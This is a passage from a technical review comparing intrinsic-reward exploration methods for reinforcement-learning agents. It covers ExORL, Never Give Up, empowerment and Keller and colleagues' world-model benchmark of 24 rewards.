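They first asked whether exploratory data was better than data from an agent with a task. On the Walker, they compared ProtoRL's data with that of an agent trained to stand. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, new agents scored 106% higher on average with ProtoRL's data than with the standing agent's. That agent's data was good for learning to stand but transferred poorly to the other tasks. New agents did almost as well on those tasks with a mixture containing only 25% ProtoRL data as with ProtoRL data alone.

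The best learning algorithm was TD3, which was not designed for fixed datasets. Algorithms designed for them usually keep the agent close to the actions in the data, because a network can badly overestimate the value of an action it has never seen. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data makes such errors less severe, so the restriction is less necessary.

No family collected the best data everywhere. On the Walker, data from ICM, ProtoRL and APS, one method from each family, was about equally useful and much better than data from random actions. DIAYN's data was best when datasets were small, and ICM's when they were large. On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight intrinsic rewards. The exploring agents moved the arm into positions outside its workspace, where the task gives little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position.

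ExORL can also credit an agent for useful things it did early in pre-training and no longer does, which a test of the final policy would not measure. Yarats and colleagues trained new agents on only the later parts of ICM's data and found that the early transitions were important too.

Researchers still use these datasets to study zero-shot performance. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) define the aim strictly as producing the best policy for any reward function with no further learning, after training only on trajectories without rewards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) pre-trains all the methods it compares on ExORL's RND data, so its results cannot be used to judge which intrinsic reward collects the best data.

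*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) informally rates the diversity of states as high in RND's data, medium in DIAYN's and low in data from random actions. The Jaco result is a reason not to treat this as a ranking of usefulness. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another. It trained the same zero-shot method on data from RND and from APS. RND's data gave higher scores on the Walker (693 against 637) and the Quadruped (725 against 698), but APS's data gave a higher score on the arm (132 against 84). The order again depended on the robot, although the experiment was meant to test parts of the learning method, not to compare datasets.

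### When coverage and reward disagree

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* measured coverage and task performance in the same agents. It used four grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7-by-7 area. The four tasks are to cross an empty room, find a key and unlock a door, find a goal among four rooms, and open a red door before a blue one. The study compared a count bonus, ICM, DIAYN and a reward for the entropy of the agent's actions, which differs from state entropy. Each agent trained for 40 million steps, with five runs per method. DIAYN used the first 25 million steps for pre-training, while the other methods combined their intrinsic reward with the task reward throughout.

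When the agent saw a simple code for each object, it learned fastest with the count bonus on every task. In the key task, it first found the reward after about 0.5 million steps on average with the count bonus, compared with 1.1 million with ICM and 1.2 million with no intrinsic reward. With DIAYN, it never found the reward during pre-training. In the four rooms, however, it found the goal after about 2,100 steps with DIAYN, compared with about 15,500 with the count bonus. These averages are rough because results varied greatly between runs.

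DIAYN's fine-tuned agents had the widest coverage on three of the four tasks, but DIAYN generally earned the least task reward. An agent can see much of a building without learning to fetch the key, open the door and go to the goal in that order. Finding the reward once is not enough to learn the task either. In the key task, agents rewarded for varied actions first found the reward after about 0.6 million steps, earlier than ICM, but took 3.3 million to find it a third time, compared with ICM's 1.7 million.

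The ranking changed again when the agent saw images. The count bonus, which now counted short codes computed from the images, did badly on most tasks, and ICM also performed poorly. The reward for varied actions did slightly better on two tasks, probably because it depends less on recognising states. The study tested only one method of each type, so it is better evidence about these particular rewards than about each type as a whole.

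Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, added danger to the comparison with a grid containing lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. They tested novelty, information gain and empowerment, first with an agent that counts transitions between known grid positions. Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often died by slipping from the ice into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. The empowerment agent never died because it stayed where it started.

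The agent's model helps explain this caution. Before the agent has tried anything in a position, its model assigns equal probability to every next state for every action, so the estimated empowerment there is zero. In a familiar position, going forward, turning left and turning right have three different, predictable results. Empowerment is then at its maximum for three actions, so the agent has no reason to leave unless information gain is added to the reward. When rewarded with the sum of empowerment and information gain, the agent explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it had little control there, and discovered more states per death than with either reward alone.

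Mantiuk and colleagues then used an agent that learns a world model from images. They pre-trained it in four kinds of grid, with or without dangerous objects and with or without random changes, and tested it on new layouts with only the task reward. Pre-training with novelty or information gain worked better for predictable grids, while empowerment worked better for random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either of their parts.

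The poor result in random grids is weaker evidence against information gain than it seems. This agent was rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the current hidden state, as in Latent Bayesian Surprise, so it kept getting rewards from randomly moving walls. A reward for information gain about the dynamics would eventually fade.

### Never Give Up

Most novelty rewards give an agent no reason to return to a familiar place, even if there is more to find beyond it. To address this, *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines episodic novelty, which compares a state with those the agent has seen since the episode began, and lifelong novelty, which compares it with everything the agent has seen in training.

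The episodic part works like a count bonus. At the start of each episode the agent clears its memory, and at each step it adds the features φ(s) of the current state. An inverse model trains these features, as in ICM, so they tend to leave out things the agent doesn't control. The reward is

r_episodic = 1/(√(Σ K(φ(s), φ(s_i))) + c)

where the sum is over the nearest neighbours s_i in memory and c is 0.001. The similarity K is ε/(d²/d_m² + ε), where d is the distance between the two sets of features, d_m is the typical distance to a near neighbour, and ε is 0.001. K is 1 for identical features and about 0.001 at the typical distance. With ten neighbours, all at the typical distance, the reward is about 10. If one of them is an exact match, the reward falls to about 1, and if all ten are, to about 0.3.

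RND supplies the lifelong part. The agent compares its current RND error with the running average:

α = 1 + (error − average error)/standard deviation

r_int = r_episodic · min(max(α, 1), 5)

A state whose RND error is two standard deviations above average has an α of 3, so its episodic reward triples. α never falls below 1, so the agent still gets a reward the first time it visits a familiar room in each episode.

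Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the episodic idea in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. Their agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could before turning back. An agent that used RND alone, or random features instead of learned ones, avoided the walls but could earn rewards just by moving back and forth, because the colours kept changing.

On Atari, their full agent was the first to get a positive score in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or other privileged information. In a simpler version of the agent, adding the lifelong part raised the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700 but lowered it in *Pitfall!* from 15,200 to 9,400. Many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so RND gives little extra reward for finding a new one. The researchers also suggested using the method to collect data for learning models of the environment.

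### Twenty-four rewards with the same kind of world model

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They compared nine knowledge-based, four data-based and eleven competence-based rewards, which they call curiosity, entropy and competency rewards, respectively. All the agents used versions of Dreamer, a system that learns a world model and trains its policies on sequences the model generates. The intrinsic reward affected the world model only by changing what data the agent collected.

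They tested three ways of learning the world model. One reconstructs the current observation from the model's hidden state, another predicts features of the next observation, and the third matches the hidden state to features of the current observation. The last two don't have to reproduce every detail of an image.

The tests included 25 control tasks, in which the agent observes joint positions and similar measurements, and Craftax Classic, a game the agent plays from images. In Craftax, the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. Agents explored for one million steps in the control tasks and five million in Craftax.

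Keller and colleagues measured performance before and after practice. For the zero-shot test, a separate policy learned the task inside the world model, using task rewards recorded during exploration. These rewards didn't influence where the agent explored, but they made the test easier than a zero-shot test as Bagot and colleagues define it, in which the training data contain no rewards. For the second test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the collected data, replaced the task policy with an untrained one, and gave the agent a limited period of practice.

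Knowledge-based rewards did best overall in the zero-shot tests. On the control tasks, many methods matched an agent trained on the task itself, but in Craftax the best result was 51% of what such an agent achieved. A simple reward based on the error in predicting the world model's next hidden state did especially well in Craftax, where many data-based and competence-based methods were no better than random exploration. When learning from images on the Walker, competence-based methods did much worse than the other two families, which still performed well. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is hard to estimate from such complicated observations.

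With practice, Never Give Up was clearly the best method in Craftax. After 500,000 steps it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. That agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, roughly six times as many. But if the five million steps of pre-training are included, starting from scratch took fewer steps for a single task, so pre-training reduces the total only if several tasks share it. Pre-training could also be worthwhile if task rewards are expensive, for example because people have to supply them.

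Keller and colleagues also averaged the benefit of pre-training over nine settings: the Walker from joint measurements, the Walker from images, and Craftax, each with all three kinds of world model. The gains below, measured after practice, are percentages of the score of an agent trained fully on the task.

| Reward | Family in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoRL | Data | +25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Knowledge | +23.8 |
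| RND | Knowledge | +20.1 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | +19.8 |
| Error in predicting the hidden state | Knowledge | +17.7 |
| ICM | Knowledge | +12.8 |
| Variant of APT | Data | −1.7 |

Extra complexity often didn't help. ICM's special features did worse than the world model's own hidden state, and two ensemble methods more elaborate than Disagreement had lower averages than it did. APT's poor result is only weak evidence against the original APT, which used contrastive learning, because the variant tested here instead trained its features to increase the distance between states and their neighbours.

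### How strong the case for curiosity is

To compare families, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards from 0 to 100 in six settings and averaged the best four from each family. They also chose the kind of world model that suited each family best. Knowledge-based rewards scored 83, data-based 65 and competence-based 53.

Comparing families by their best four rewards favours large families. If the rewards had a random order that was the same in every setting, the best four of the nine knowledge-based rewards would average about 77, and the best four of the eleven competence-based rewards about 82. The data-based family would average 50, because it has only four rewards and all of them count. The advantage would be smaller if the order varied between settings, but this selection probably explains some of the gap between the knowledge-based and data-based families. It cannot explain the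 low score of the competence-based family, which has the most rewards.

The comparison also depends on how the methods are classified. The study classes Never Give Up as knowledge-based, but its episodic part is a nearest-neighbour reward much like APT's, and its lifelong part is RND, which Srinivas and Abbeel class as data-based. Neither part measures how badly the agent predicted the result of its action. If Never Give Up and RND were moved to the data-based family, that family would have the three highest averages in the table. However, the lead over Disagreement is small, and the knowledge-based family would still include the simple prediction error that did so well in Craftax without practice.

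Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up succeeded in Craftax because its memory helps with achievements that build on one another. But their version compares each state only with earlier states in the same sequence, and the sequences that train the exploration policy are just 15 steps long. The agent may therefore have benefited from avoiding repetition over short periods rather than from memory of much earlier steps in the game.

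The aims of pre-training also conflicted in this study's Craftax experiments. Training the new task policy longer inside the world model improved its initial performance but made it worse at learning from later practice. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy became fitted too closely to what the model had already learned. An intrinsic reward that does well in the zero-shot test may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that will keep learning.

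### Skills the world model cannot use

Judging intrinsic rewards by world models seems to favour knowledge-based methods, which are designed to produce an accurate model. This bias is limited because the final score is task reward, not prediction accuracy, and good coverage can also improve a model. ProtoRL's high average shows that a data-based reward can do well by this standard. In a simulated kitchen, ProtoRL was also the only method with any success at turning on a stove burner, though it succeeded only 20% of the time.

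The comparison is less fair to competence-based methods, because the world model predicts the result of each action, not of each skill, and the task policy cannot use the skills learned in pre-training. DADS, for example, was designed to plan with a network that predicts where each skill leads, but here it contributes only the data collected while practising its skills. Keller and colleagues chose this design to keep the agents comparable, and acknowledge that planning with skills might help in long tasks. Their study therefore tests how useful skills are for collecting data, which is not the main reason to learn them.

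This handicap doesn't explain why competence-based methods fell so far behind when learning from images, because the world model also ignored skills in the tests that used joint measurements. It also isn't the only reason they lag, since they did worst overall in URLB, where agents kept their pre-trained policies. A fairer test would let each agent keep what its reward was meant to produce, whether a model, a dataset or a set of skills, and give all agents the same amount of practice.
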